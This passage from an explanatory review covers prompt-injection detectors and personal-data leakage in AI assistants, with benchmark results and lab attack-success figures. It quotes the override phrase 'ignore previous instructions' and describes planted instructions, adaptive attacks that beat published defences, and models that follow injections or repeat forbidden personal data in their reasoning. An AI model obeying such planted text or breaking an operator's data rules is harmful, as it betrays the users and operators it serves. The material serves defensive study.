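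This design is weaker against attackers who want the assistant to do its normal task but get the wrong answer, because the data may not need to contain an instruction. A spammer, for example, could reword a post until a spam filter accepts it. Liu and colleagues found their detector less effective when the injected and target tasks were the same.

The check also doesn't take the user's request into account. If the student's question were the text under test, an easily hijacked model might answer it and leave out the key. Known-answer detection therefore works much better on documents and tool results than on user messages.

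DataSentinel's default detection model, Mistral-7B, has roughly 80 times as many parameters as the larger Prompt Guard model, which has 86 million. But it only has to generate a short key, while a judge model may generate paragraphs of reasoning.

### Activation probes

A developer who runs the assistant's model directly can use its internal calculations to detect prompt injections. As the model reads, each layer produces a vector, called a hidden state or activation, for every token. The hidden state at the last token can reflect everything before it. An activation probe is a simple classifier trained on these vectors.

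Fomin takes the hidden state $h_l$ from layer $l$ at the last token of the user's message, just before the markers that open the assistant's reply. Logistic regression turns it into a probability:

$$p(\text{malicious}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_l + b)}}$$

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight from $w$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Fomin tested, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,097 parameters. It adds negligible computation because the model has to read the message anyway. Fomin used the last layer by default, though the best layer and token position varied by dataset.

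That hidden state mixes the effects of the user's task and any documents the model has read. TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, developed largely at Microsoft, tries to isolate the effect of the external data. It records the hidden state at the last token after the model has read only the user's task, and again after the model has read the task together with the data. It then subtracts the first from the second:

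$$\Delta_l = h_l(\text{task} \oplus \text{data}) - h_l(\text{task})$$

A logistic regression classifies the difference $\Delta_l$. If the task is to summarise an email, an ordinary email should change the content the model works with but not its task, whereas an injected instruction adds another task. To make the added task easier to detect, TaskTracker wraps both inputs in an instruction to list the requests the model is about to carry out, although further tests suggested that the wrapper may be unnecessary.

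To build the training data, Abdelnabi and colleagues inserted ordinary instructions, such as trivia questions and language exercises, into paragraphs from a reading-comprehension dataset. The data contained no attacks, so the probe had to learn signs of a new task and could not rely on typical attack phrases.

Another experiment tested whether probes could distinguish instructions from questions that merely appear in a text. Some paragraphs told the model to answer a question, while others included the same question as part of the prose, along the lines of "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?" In one model, a probe on the first layer barely told them apart, with an AUC of 0.62, while a probe on a later layer reached 0.997. The later layers evidently contain information about whether a question is a request. A detector needs the same information to avoid flagging a web page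 that explains the phrase "ignore previous instructions".

Abdelnabi and colleagues also found similar signals whether or not the model carried out the injected task, so TaskTracker flags failed attempts too.

The main drawback of a probe is that it needs access to the model's hidden states. The provider has this access, but a company that uses the model through the provider's interface usually doesn't. Developers also have to train a probe for each model, but this takes few resources, and 5% of the training data, about 40,000 examples, was enough for excellent results. TaskTracker requires extra processing by the assistant's model, but only when new external data arrives.

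### Attention-based detectors

TaskTracker treats any instruction in external data as a violation, even one that helps with the user's task. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, give the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker. The checker returns "simplify complex sentences", which is an instruction but also what the user wanted. AlignSentinel therefore sorts text into three classes: text with an instruction that conflicts with the intended task, text with one that supports it, and text with no instruction.

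AlignSentinel detects prompt injections using attention weights. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. For every token, a head assigns weights to the tokens before it, which determine how much each one contributes to the token's new vector. AlignSentinel collects the weights that link the text under inspection to the higher-priority instruction, which is the user's request for a tool result and the system prompt for a user's message. Jia and colleagues found that these weights were generally lower when the text contained an instruction that conflicted with the higher-priority one.

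For token $i$ in the inspected text $x$ and token $j$ in the higher instruction $s$, the weights from all layers and heads form a vector $z_{ij}$. The simpler version of AlignSentinel averages these vectors over every pair of tokens:

$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{|x|\,|s|} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} z_{ij}$$

A small neural network then turns $\bar{z}$ into probabilities for the three classes. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each vector contains 1,024 numbers. A 500-token tool result and a 50-token request produce 25,000 such vectors, and the average reduces them to one. Averaging could hide a few revealing pairs, so the second version passes each vector through part of the network before averaging. This version was generally more accurate but needs more computation.

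An earlier method, AttentionTracker, averages the weights from a few selected heads and compares the result with a threshold. AlignSentinel uses all the heads and learns how to combine them. The third class also helps, even for an operator who only wants to catch attacks, because supporting and conflicting instructions can have similar wording and attention patterns. Separate labels give the classifier clearer examples of the difference.

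In the furniture shop, this could solve part of the supplier problem. When an employee types "Do what the supplier asks in this email", AlignSentinel receives that request as input, which supports allowing an instruction to change a delivery date. The input gives much less support for blocking a request for the customer list, because the employee's sentence seems to cover that too. The shop's rule against sharing the list might be in the system prompt, which AlignSentinel doesn't compare with tool results.

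AlignSentinel made almost no errors on its authors' own benchmark, which GPT-4o generated. It would be harder to run on live traffic than a probe, because it needs the model's attention weights. Much of the software that serves language models saves time and memory by calculating attention in small blocks and never storing the full set of these weights. An operator would have to give up some of that saving to extract them.

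### What the laboratories run

AI companies publish much less about their own detectors. Microsoft sells one called Prompt Shields. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe it as a proprietary "black-box classifier", although most of them worked at Microsoft. According to Akinrele and Gowda, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a 2025 model, describes protections for user input, tool interactions and final outputs, and mentions prompt injection in browsing, coding and tool use. This description doesn't identify which detection method OpenAI uses.

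When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it said that its Claude for Chrome browser extension scans all untrusted content that enters the model's context window (everything the model can draw on for its next reply). Its classifiers look for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements. A text-only encoder like Prompt Guard can't inspect images, so Anthropic must be using at least one other kind of detector. Anthropic has released several models since then, and these defenses may have changed.

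When one of these classifiers detects an attack, the system adjusts Claude's behaviour. This could make false alarms less disruptive than blocking would. If the student from the earlier example opened a web page about prompt injection, a mistaken flag might make the assistant more cautious but still let it explain the phrase. Anthropic also uses simulated web pages to train the model itself to recognise and refuse injected instructions.

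## How reliable is prompt injection detection?

Developers usually test a prompt injection detector on texts from the same datasets used to train it, and many report near-perfect scores. In 2026, several research groups tested detectors on texts from other sources, and the scores fell, in some cases to no better than guessing. How far they fell depended on the detector, the kind of attack and the harmless texts tested alongside it.

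### Holding out a whole dataset

In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher mixes all the examples, splits them into parts (often five), trains the detector on all but one part and tests it on the one left over, then repeats this until each part has been tested. The test examples are new to the detector, but it has learned from others from the same datasets. This can make the test far too easy, because each dataset has its own formatting and style, and most of the 18 datasets in Fomin's collection contain only attacks or only harmless texts. For example, one harmless dataset consists of old office emails from the energy company Enron. A detector that learned to recognise their layout would label them all correctly without learning anything about prompt injection.

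Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. Fomin trained a detector on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset. For an activation probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912. This means that the chance of a random harmless text outscoring a random attack rose from about 0.4% to 8.8%, a 22-fold increase. For probes on three other models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

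Results on individual datasets vary widely around the average. On one mixture of jailbreaks and injections, the Llama probe's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when that source was left out of training, while on another it barely changed. When InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions planted in tool results, was left out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks and a probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Operators cannot easily tell which of these cases their own traffic will resemble.

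Fomin looked for the reason with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal calculations into thousands of features, each ideally tied to one recognisable concept. Fomin counted a feature as a dataset shortcut if leaving out a single dataset cut its weight in the detector to half or less. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B and 44% in Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off, and other cut-offs gave between 14% and 56%.

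Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop, because removing the 14 identified in Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Other features compensated for them. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight in training, didn't eliminate the drop either.

Most companies can't use an activation probe, so ready-made text classifiers matter more to them. Fomin ran two on the same collection, and they failed in opposite ways. Protect AI's model flagged only 4.2% of harmless texts, but caught just 8% of indirect injections. A model from deepset caught more than 99.9% of indirect injections and also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. An operator who asked only about recall would choose deepset's model and then block four innocent messages out of five. (Protect AI's model also caught none of the outright harmful requests, which is less of a fault in an injection detector.)

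An LLM judge can swing between similar extremes without any change of model. Fomin's four prompts for Llama-3.1-8B gave these results on about 10,000 texts:

| Judge's prompt | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no examples | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the judge as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

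With the last prompt, the judge wrongly flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset, so that prompt looks best only if false alarms are ignored. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and a stronger judge may vary less between prompts. Still, an operator who rewrites a judge's prompt should test the result as if it were a new detector.

### Harmless messages about security

Many people mention attacks for harmless reasons, like the student who asked what "ignore previous instructions" means. Security staff, teachers and programmers do so as part of their ordinary work. Li and Liu built the NotInject dataset in 2024 to measure how often detectors misclassify this kind of text. It contains 339 harmless prompts with words that are common in injections. On these prompts, the accuracy of leading detectors fell to around 60%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

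Newer detectors still have this problem. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set three released detectors to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then ran them on NotInject. Protect AI's model flagged 46% of the NotInject prompts, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19%, and the smaller one flagged 13%.

A language model wrote NotInject's prompts around a list of suspicious words, so they may not resemble what people actually type. To find more realistic examples, Shire and Kim (2026) took 872 harmless prompts for *PIDS-Bench* from three public collections, most of them from a large log of chatbot conversations. They selected prompts by topic, such as security, system prompts or the behaviour of models, not by whether a detector had flagged them. Two people checked a sample of 200 from the wider stress set and agreed on whether the text was harmless in 199 cases.

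Shire and Kim's strongest detector, a DeBERTa classifier they trained themselves, reached an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data, where it flagged 1.2% of harmless texts. But it flagged 31% of the 872 security-related prompts, which an operator could not have predicted from its F1.

The usual remedy for false alarms is a higher threshold. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on three kinds of detector, training each five times. No detector reached an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the security-related prompts at any threshold. With F1 kept at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-positive rates averaged 23% for the DeBERTa classifier, 28% for a smaller neural classifier and 24% for a simple model based on word counts.

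In one training run, the DeBERTa classifier gave 63% of the harmless stress prompts a score of 0.1 or less, and 32% a score of 0.9 or more. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would therefore clear at most one in twenty of these prompts. To clear the rest, the operator would have to set the threshold so high that some real attacks would also get through. If a harmless question about firewalls scores 0.97 and an attack scores 0.96, no threshold can pass the question and block the attack. Errors with scores near the middle of the scale would be easier to fix, because a small change to the threshold could correct them.

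Adding harmless security texts to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on a separate set of prompts that Shire and Kim had written in a similar style. It did not help on prompts from public collections, where the false-positive rate stayed far above 10%. This resembles Fomin's result, since the detectors again did best on texts similar to their training data.

Some false alarms come from vocabulary alone. A fixed list of attack patterns, which Shire and Kim included as a lower bound, caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 23% of the harmless stress prompts. Meta's larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15% of those prompts, but it caught only 37% of the attacks in the ordinary test.

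These are stress sets, so 31% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic, where the false-positive rate depends on what an operator's users write about. Suppose the DeBERTa classifier flags 31% of harmless messages about security and 1.2% of all other harmless messages. If one in a hundred harmless messages concerns security, as at a furniture shop, the overall false-positive rate would be about 1.5%. If half do, as might happen at a company that sells firewalls, it would be about 16%.

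### Misses that look safe

An operator could tolerate more missed attacks if the detector reported low confidence on them, because the software could send uncertain cases to a person or a slower judge. Biswas tested whether detectors do this. The test used thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a dataset of ordinary, direct questions and commands, then kept them fixed while the attacks changed. This is roughly what happens when a company sets up a detector once and leaves it running.

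| Attacks missed | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Direct injections | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Scams and misinformation planted in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Planted instructions that change the model's task | 69% | 69% | 97% |

All three detectors did well on jailbreaks and did worst on planted instructions with no harmful content of their own. Many indirect injections are like this, including the furniture shop's delivery-address email, and they contain little that would alert a detector that has mostly learned to recognise harmful content.

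The missed attacks had average scores of about 0.01 or less. Biswas points out that this is partly unavoidable, because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028 and any missed attack had to score below the threshold. Even so, a reviewer who receives only the doubtful texts never sees these attacks.

Biswas also examined calibration, or how closely a detector's scores match the actual frequency of attacks. If a detector is well calibrated, about a tenth of the texts that score 0.1 are attacks. On the planted scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard had a low overall calibration error of 0.062, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907.

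The gap arises because attacks made up only about 7% of the test set, which had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. A detector that scored everything near zero would detect nothing, but it would be right about the other 93% and have an overall error of about 0.07. For attacks alone, the measure amounts to the distance between the average score and 1, so the figure of 0.907 means that the average attack scored about 0.09. This is a good description of how the detector misses attacks, but it isn't calibration in the usual sense.

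Operators can fix such misses with a new threshold for some detectors but not others. On the instructions that changed the model's task, Protect AI's model had an AUC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Even when Biswas chose a new threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents in the same test, the model missed 99% of the attacks. An LLM judge based on Qwen2.5-7B missed 80.5% of the same attacks at its original threshold, but its AUC was 0.91 and it flagged only about 0.1% of the harmless documents. The judge ranked the texts well but its threshold was too high, so an operator could lower it to catch more attacks.

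All the planted attacks in this study came from one source, and most of the texts were short, so the exact rates may not apply to long reports or web pages. When Biswas ran the attacks against two small open models, about two in five succeeded. The attacks that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught.

A defence without a separate detector can also have a good AUC and still miss many attacks. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, tested language models that sort news articles by topic. An attacker adds text to an article to make the model choose the wrong topic, and a safeguard raises an alarm when the model's confidence in its answer is low. Wrong answers caused by an attack usually had lower confidence than normal answers, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93. But when the safeguard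 was set to raise false alarms on 5% of clean articles, it missed 36% to 73% of the successful attacks on three large models.

Most answers on clean articles had near-total confidence. A threshold that flags 5% of clean articles therefore catches only the least confident answers, and an answer that an attack has pushed to a confidence of 0.73 still passes. When the researchers used an attack written with the safeguard in mind, the safeguard missed it 95% to 100% of the time.

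A safeguard's miss rate can vary widely when its threshold is set on few harmless examples. On OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Yao and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 clean articles at random and set the threshold on them. In 95% of the draws, the safeguard missed between 24% and 64% of the basic attacks, depending only on which articles they drew. A company that sets its threshold on an afternoon's messages could easily get a much worse detector than it thinks it has.

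### Web pages and screenshots

Browser agents read whole web pages, which are longer than most test prompts and full of legitimate instructions such as "Click here to continue". *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this setting, built largely at the AI search company Perplexity. Of its 38,675 attacked pages, 32,187 carry injections that a browser agent had encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Each attacked page has a clean copy, identical except for the injection, so a detector can't do well by recognising the topic or layout of attacked pages, as it could in many of Fomin's datasets.

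The researchers prompted 16 models to act as detectors and trained a small one, BrowseSafe-Guard. The table gives results for four of them on pages in HTML, the code that browsers read. The recall figures are calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates, using the fact that half the pages are attacks.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 0.98 |
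| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% | 0.20 |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the prompted models but flagged one clean page in seven, so a browser agent that stopped at every flag would be tiresome to use. Opus 5.5 flagged far fewer clean pages but missed about a fifth of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard beat both with only 0.8 billion parameters, at about $0.18 per thousand pages compared with $19 or more for the leading models.

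There are two reasons to be careful with that result. First, BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection and the other models were not, which gave it the kind of advantage that leave-one-dataset-out testing removes. Second, a live page became a candidate for the collection only if the agent's own classifier or a list of 25 patterns had flagged it. Injections that both missed never entered the benchmark, so recall on real traffic could well be lower.

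The form of the page mattered as well. Some agents read Markdown, a simplified text version, or the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers create for screen readers. Chen and colleagues checked that the injection survived in each version, so the attack was the same every time. BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate was still more than five times as high on Markdown as on HTML. GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, caught 74% of attacks in its best single version and 88% when a flag on any of the three counted. (Checking three versions also gives a clean page three chances of a false alarm.)

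Most models did worse on screenshots than on text versions of the page. A separate version of BrowseSafe-Guard for images reached an F1 of 0.93 with a false-positive rate of 6%. The best of four prompted models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reached 0.79 and flagged 28% of clean pages. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 0.78 on its best text version to 0.38 on screenshots. Buyers of a detector for browser agents need to know which form of the page the vendor tested, because a score on HTML is a poor guide to performance on screenshots.

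### Attackers who try again

All the tests so far, apart from one of Yao and colleagues' attacks, used fixed attacks that were not adapted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) found that attackers who adapted to the defence got past most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

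Chen and colleagues measured the same effect on browser agents that had no separate detector. The original injections from the web succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks across seven agents. When the injections were revised based on the agent's responses, for up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five. A low success rate for attacks copied from the web is therefore weak evidence that an agent would resist a determined attacker, and high recall on a fixed test set is similarly weak evidence that a detector would catch one.

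### What a classifier adds to a trained model

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, raises the more basic objection that detection tries to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. Databases faced a similar problem with SQL injection, where attackers hide commands in data. Developers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equivalent way to separate them. David C concludes that defences can reduce the risk but may never remove it, and that developers should limit the damage a successful injection can do.

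The objection applies equally to training a model to ignore planted instructions. But a model can learn a distinction that its design doesn't enforce. Abdelnabi and colleagues, for example, could tell from probes of a model's later layers whether a question was a request or just part of the text. Reliability is therefore better judged by how often a model and its safeguards act on the distinction correctly, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on this.

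Anthropic's figures are the most useful because they include results with and without safeguards. Professional testers attacked Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, in 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. VentureBeat, citing the system card (the document that describes a model's safety tests), reports that 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives later figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

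| Model and setting | Attack success without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.7% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5, browser | 0.93% | Not given |

Each row shows what the safeguards add to a given model. In the browser, they stopped about 98% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.8, but in coding they stopped only about 70%. The column without safeguards shows what changed in the models themselves, mainly through training. In that column, the attack success rate in the browser fell by about 88% from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. It isn't clear whether the 3.7% is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of environments in which at least one attempt did. The share of environments can't be lower than the share of attempts, so the improvement is at least as large as it looks,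 provided the two tests were equally hard.

Safeguards make less difference as the model itself improves. They lowered the attack success rate by 31 percentage points for Opus 4.8 but by only 3.7 for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 without safeguards did almost as well as Opus 4.8 with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also lists resistance to prompt injection among the model's largest gains in agent safety. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, notes further improvement against indirect injections.

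According to The Decoder, the safeguards for Opus 5 have two layers. One is a classifier that scans incoming content for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. The published rates don't separate the two, so the classifier could account for most of the effect or rather little of it. Meta's figures don't isolate the effect of its classifier, Prompt Guard 2, either. VentureBeat reports that Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck, a tool that audits an agent's behaviour, together cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark.

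OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the success rate of attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI credits adversarial training, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red generates injections and the model learns to resist them. GPT-Red also generated the attacks for this evaluation. If they resembled the training attacks, the figure may be too favourable, as with ordinary cross-validation. OpenAI also had the security company Gray Swan test the model, which helps to guard against this bias.

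A separate detector can catch injections that a model still follows despite its training. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages containing injections, then gave the same models ordinary tasks on those pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page during classification. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on nearly 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5. A second call to the same model, used only for detection, could have stopped many of these attacks, but Sonnet 5 also flagged at least a fifth of clean pages when used this way.

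The laboratory figures are consistent with David C's expectation that defences would lower the risk. The zero for Opus 5 comes from 129 scenarios, and even if these were a random sample of real situations, it would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's odds. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 39%. A low attack success rate also doesn't measure how much legitimate work the safeguards interrupt, since a safeguard that blocked every web page would score zero too.

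Which column of the table applies to a buyer depends on how they use the model. VentureBeat notes that the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 came from Anthropic's own products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, which have safeguards that developers don't get through Anthropic's API. A company that built its own browser agent on Opus 4.8 therefore started from 31.5% and had to supply its own detector.

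## What counts as personal data, and when has it leaked?

Whether personal data has leaked depends on who receives it, much as whether a sentence is a prompt injection depends on who wrote it and what authority they have. A customer's address belongs in the furniture shop's delivery order but not in another customer's chat. An operator needs to know whether a text contains personal data and whether that data is going somewhere it shouldn't, but most detectors help only with the first question.

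### Definitions and lists

A widely used American definition comes from *Guide to Protecting the Confidentiality of Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* (McCallister, Grance and Scarfone, 2010), published by the US standards agency NIST as Special Publication 800-122. The definition covers any information about an individual that an agency keeps, including details that can identify someone, such as a name or social security number, and anything linked or linkable to the person, such as medical or employment records. NIST's glossary entry *PII* also gives a later government wording, which is limited to information that can identify someone, "either alone or when combined with other information".

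European law uses the term "personal data", which Article 4(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identifiable indirectly, for example through location data or an online identifier. The information itself doesn't have to help identify anyone. Suppose the shop's records contain the line "Order 58213: the sofa squeaks". The squeak doesn't help trace the customer, so it probably isn't PII under the later US wording, but it is personal data under the GDPR because the shop can look up who placed the order.

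Replacing names with codes doesn't necessarily change this. The European Commission advises that coded data remains personal if someone can use it to re-identify a person. A complaint that begins "[NAME-1] writes" is therefore still personal data if the shop keeps a record of whose name it removed. The legal definition of personal data may change. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Commission proposed a revised definition in November 2025, partly in response to a court ruling on coded data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

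Software needs a more concrete test than "identifiable", so most detectors come with a list of data types, such as card numbers and phone numbers. *The PII Problem* (Schwartz and Solove, 2011) explains why a fixed list can't capture everything that identifies someone. The paper criticises privacy laws, but its argument applies equally to software. A Massachusetts law, for example, required companies to report a breach if it exposed a name together with a social security, driver's licence, account or card number. A breach that exposed names and medical records appeared to fall outside the law, though most patients would want to know about it.

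A list also goes out of date as people find new ways to combine data. In one California case, a shop asked a customer for her ZIP code (a US postcode) as she paid by card. It then used a commercial database to find her home address from the ZIP code and the name on her card. Two lower courts held that a ZIP code isn't personal because it describes a group. The state's supreme court reversed the decision in 2011, but on the narrow ground that a ZIP code is part of an address, which left open how to treat other facts that seem harmless.

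Open-ended definitions have problems too. A US law on video rentals defines PII as "information which identifies a person", which Schwartz and Solove call tautological. A very broad definition could cover nearly all information and become unworkable. Schwartz and Solove propose judging the risk of identification in each context, with stricter duties for data about identified people than for data about people who could be identified. A company can follow this approach in its privacy policy, but it is hard to build into a detector that reads one message at a time.

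### Three harmless facts

Privacy researchers usually distinguish direct identifiers from quasi-identifiers. A direct identifier, such as a passport number or email address, identifies one person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as a job title or postcode, does so only in combination with other facts. Sensitive attributes, such as a diagnosis or political opinion, may not identify anyone, but disclosing them can harm the person they describe.

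A ZIP code, a date of birth and a gender are all quasi-identifiers, and each is true of thousands of people. Schwartz and Solove cite an estimate by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that the three together are enough to identify 87% of people in the United States. Rough arithmetic shows why the figure is so high. Eighty years of birth dates and two genders give 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. If 10,000 people live in a ZIP code and are spread evenly over these combinations, the chance that a given resident shares theirs with nobody else is

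$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{58{,}400}\right)^{9{,}999} \approx 84\%$$

A detector that checks each fact separately can't measure this risk. It would raise too many false alarms if it flagged every date and postcode, but would miss the combination if it ignored them. The facts may also be spread over several messages, and some services scan only one message at a time.

Chat histories are especially revealing because people mention many small facts about themselves, often in more detail than in search queries. In 2006 the internet company AOL released 20 million search queries that it considered anonymous. Reporters soon identified one user, a 62-year-old widow, from searches that included her surname, her town and a local housing development.

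Researchers disagree even about which direct identifiers count as personal data. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) gives two examples, the last four digits of a card number and a business phone number. Hsu and Berlin wrote detailed definitions for 12 kinds of identifier and had a language model relabel two public test sets. In one set, the new labels removed most of the positive examples in five categories, including card and passport numbers. For example, "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" had been labeled as containing a passport number, though nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the disputed labels and agreed with the new ones only about 70% of the time, so the right answer is often unclear. A detector's recall on PII therefore depends on whose labels the tester used, much as it does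 for prompt injection.

Hsu and Berlin designed their detector to find every identifier that is clear from its context, and left the developers of each application to decide which ones matter. That division of work is sensible, but the developers then need a way to decide.

### When a flow becomes a leak

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a way to make this decision, called contextual integrity. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information. Each setting, such as a clinic or a shop, has norms about who may pass on what. Whether a flow follows those norms depends on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A flow that breaks the norms of its setting violates privacy, even if the information isn't secret.

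The table applies this to one customer's home address at the furniture shop.

| Sender | Recipient | Terms | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | The courier, through the assistant | To deliver a sofa | Proper |
| The assistant | An employee | To rearrange the delivery | Proper |
| The assistant | The same employee | To visit the customer uninvited | Leak |
| The assistant | Another customer | None; the software mixed up two sessions | Leak |

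A detector that sees only the address can't distinguish these cases. If it also had the session owner's identity, it could detect when the address is disclosed to another customer. The employee's two requests are harder to distinguish because they may use the same words and differ only in a purpose the employee doesn't state.

Contextual integrity is more useful for explaining obvious leaks than for settling disputes. It relies on shared norms, which may not exist yet for newer practices. For example, some customers would accept the shop sending their complaints to an AI company to be summarised, while others would object. In such cases the operator has to write a rule before a detector can enforce it.

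### How data gets out of an assistant

Users cause many leaks unintentionally while doing ordinary work. For example, when an employee pastes a customer's complaint into an assistant that another company runs, that company receives the customer's name and address. To prevent this, a detector has to scan the message before it leaves the employer's systems.

An assistant can also reveal data from a file or tool to the wrong person. If the shop's order-lookup tool doesn't check who is asking, a customer who mistypes an order number could receive a stranger's address. (An attacker can cause similar leaks with a prompt injection.) Checking the user's permissions would prevent this more reliably than a PII detector, which may have no information about whose address it is reading.

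A model may also reproduce personal data that it memorised during training. Software can look for this by comparing the reply with everything the model received in the conversation, including typed messages and tool results. An address that appears only in the reply was either memorised or invented, but the comparison can't show which.

Personal data can also end up in logs, as the blocked card number did in AWS's plain-text records, or in a model's written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes models repeat more personal data. They gave six models invented details of 11 kinds, from names to social security numbers, then asked for them back, either directly or with an instruction to reason step by step. They ran 100 trials for each combination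 of model and data type. They counted a leak whenever a detail reappeared in the reasoning or the answer, assuming that the operator had forbidden the assistant to repeat personal data.

| Model | All 11 types, direct | All 11 types, with reasoning | Social security numbers, direct | Social security numbers, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 64% | 3% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 77% | 0% | 50% |
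| Claude Opus | 46% | 85% | 0% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 | 56% | 99% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3 | 65% | 94% | 12% | 88% |
| Mixtral | 92% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

On average, the leakage rate rose from 52% to 86%. With reasoning, the models repeated names, job titles and similar details 98% of the time, compared with 55% for card and social security numbers. Ahrend and colleagues also tested several detectors on the output, and none worked best for every model.

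These rates, including the 86%, measure how often a model breaks a rule against repeating data, not how often strangers would receive it. The details came from the same user who asked for them back, and by Nissenbaum's standard it is usually proper to tell people their own email address. Breaking the rule matters more when the data concerns someone else, or when the reasoning goes into a log that many employees can read. An operator who scans only the final answer would miss the copy in the reasoning.

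Reasoning may also not account for the whole increase. Unlike the direct question, the step-by-step request required a fixed format with a list of steps and a final answer, and the format alone could have led some models to repeat the details. A separate test used six of the data types and varied how many tokens the models could spend on reasoning. In that test, reasoning raised leakage by only 20% for Llama 3.3 and 6.7% for DeepSeek-R1, far less than in the main test. Most models reached their full leakage rate at the smallest allowance of 138 tokens, so shortening the reasoning would do little to protect the data. But o3's rate rose from almost zero to 53% as the allowance grew to 1,035 tokens, partly because the smaller limits had cut its responses short. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

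### Which details does the request need?

An operator can reduce leaks by removing personal data that a request doesn't need. If a manager asks whether an applicant suits a research job, the model needs the applicant's education and experience but not their phone number. *PII-Bench* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can make this distinction. Its 2,842 samples cover 55 subcategories of PII. Each sample contains a description of one or more people, a question, and a list of the details needed to answer it. A language model wrote the texts, and human annotators checked them.

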